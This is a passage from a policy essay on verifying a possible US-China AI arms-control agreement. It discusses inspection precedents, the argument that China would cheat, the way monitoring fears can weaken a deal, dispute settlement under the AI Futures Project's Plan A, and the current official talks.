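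The stakes were also smaller. Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the treaty took effect, so the plant that the United States opened to inspectors no longer made the banned product. The leading AI companies would be opening the sites their current business depends on.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add two practical differences between inspecting AI and inspecting nuclear or chemical weapons. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an AI inspectorate would struggle to keep good staff. The 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

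In their data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, 95 per cent of inspections under two-party agreements used the states' own inspectors, so an American-Chinese deal would probably do the same. All ten clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and similar systems came from two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. A similar ban on disguising power lines or cooling equipment would make hidden data centres easier to find, while revealing little about what the declared ones do.

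### The objection that China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against any agreement. They write that Beijing "intends to cheat". They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and in Soviet violations during the Cold War.

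They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because counting hardware does not show what a model is doing. They say Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the part of the article containing this argument. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

The difference in legal systems is a serious problem for any rule that each government enforces on its own companies, but it matters less when the other side's inspectors have removed a cable. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, accepts that Chinese regulators may lack the independence to enforce a treaty, but points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies.

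Distrust has not always prevented agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states expecting deception have sometimes taken a calculated risk on deals with intensive verification when political change at home made the future uncertain. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control is possible when relations are tense, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

The Versailles example supports a narrower conclusion than Dodge and Hochberg draw from it. They themselves say that other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have fixed that, but the example does not show that inspections fail to detect cheating.

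Their alternative has a detection problem too. They cite an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore, and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, as evidence that current controls have gaps. Closing those gaps would require much of the chip tracking that a treaty would. They also cite estimates that America's advantage in key inputs will last five to ten years. Denying chips to China would not reduce the risk that an American company loses control of its own system.

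In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, takes a position between outright rejection and a treaty. He does not currently expect good faith from Beijing on AI safety. He recommends combining narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls, to change what China stands to gain from a deal.

### Would the leader or the follower agree?

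China may not want an intrusive deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and lists fields in which China leads, including electricity, batteries and industrial robots. A confident, rising power might not see an eight-month gap as a threat to its survival, and would then see little reason to open its data centres.

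One of the plan's creators replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would be less interested in a deal, but the United States might be more interested. This is plausible, but both countries have to want the agreement at the same time. Daley thinks monitoring is most acceptable when neither side is sure that a temporary lead will last. A leader that expects a permanent monopoly has little reason to join.

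Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which each state may continue development but must declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This would give early warning of a rival's progress but would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections could also serve as cover for spying. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks. Daley uses the episode to show that science alone cannot decide how much verification is enough, and describes a loop that could trap AI negotiations:

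1. The prover fears spying and restricts access.
2. The restrictions leave the verifier less certain that the prover is complying.
3. Opponents of the deal use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes the prover more afraid of spying.

Better verification technology can lead to a weaker agreement. Software that is good at spotting a banned training run may also be good at working out secrets from harmless-looking records. The party being inspected would then offer less data.

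The loop threatens recomputation and work accounting more than shutdowns, because smarter software can extract no more information from a power meter that reads zero. But if politicians rejected every data-rich check as too revealing and every simpler one as too uncertain, their only remaining option would be to switch everything off. The loop would then raise the economic cost of an agreement until one side refused to pay it.

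Daley proposes two ways to slow it down. First, a monitoring device should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could collect, and the prover should be able to check what the device recorded and passed on. Daley calls this filterability, and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. Second, the two sides should jointly test possible ways of cheating, using agreed assumptions, so that opponents can't easily present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. A group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban over two decades, but work on AI would have to move in much shorter cycles.

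### After the alarm

Critics of Plan A also ask what happens after a check finds something. Under the plan, each government could destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted the loss of its own. The plan gives much less detail on how the two would settle disagreements before that point. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban.

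The critical essay objects that this leaves decisions to bargaining power, when states usually sign agreements to make such contests more predictable. In a later comment, its author adds that mutual destruction works better as a deterrent for nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a launch, whereas the warning sign of dangerous AI might be a disputed expert judgement. A country whose economy relied less on AI might even gain from destroying everyone's chips.

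Plan A's creator replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design, and argued that even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission offers a modest model. The two sides used this standing body to settle disputes about inspections. Like Plan A, it relied on negotiation, but it met regularly and dealt with defined questions.

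Others argue that evidence alone won't enforce an agreement, because somebody has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or a secret project. Plan A lists regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate risks among the ways it might fail. The threat of losing all their chips might deter governments from deliberate cheating, but it would not stop officials from explaining away bad news. One of these critics wants officials to commit to standards of conduct, such as telling the truth even when it hurts them. This can't do much harm, but agreed responses to suspicious evidence would probably be more dependable.

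Daley suggests a graded set of penalties, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market. Each step should be small enough that a government would use it. If one recomputed answer fails, the verifier might recheck a thousand more. Both sides held the missile wagon at Votkinsk for eight days, which is a precedent for stopping the disputed activity first and arguing afterwards. That dispute took about a month to settle, which would be too long to let suspect chips keep running.

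A state that learns of a secret site from a spy may stay silent to protect the spy, or accuse its rival without showing its evidence. Coe and Vaynman mention this "disclosure dilemma". Jointly installed meters and taps help because both governments already have the records. But a hidden site would have no such devices, so the accuser may have only intelligence that it does not want to share.

### What the two governments are discussing

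None of the official talks comes close to this. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*, reports that some experts valued the summit's working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

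*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November by 12 authors from the United States, China and elsewhere, examines how to turn broad aims into specific claims that a rival can check. It treats oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary ways to check them. The authors do not claim that the tools are ready. They think that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and discussions with governments and industry.

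Rivals could start developing verification tools that both sides trust at a small test site. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run checks on private data. If its first tests used only public models and invented customer data, American and Chinese engineers could work together to try to defeat the tools without risking real secrets.
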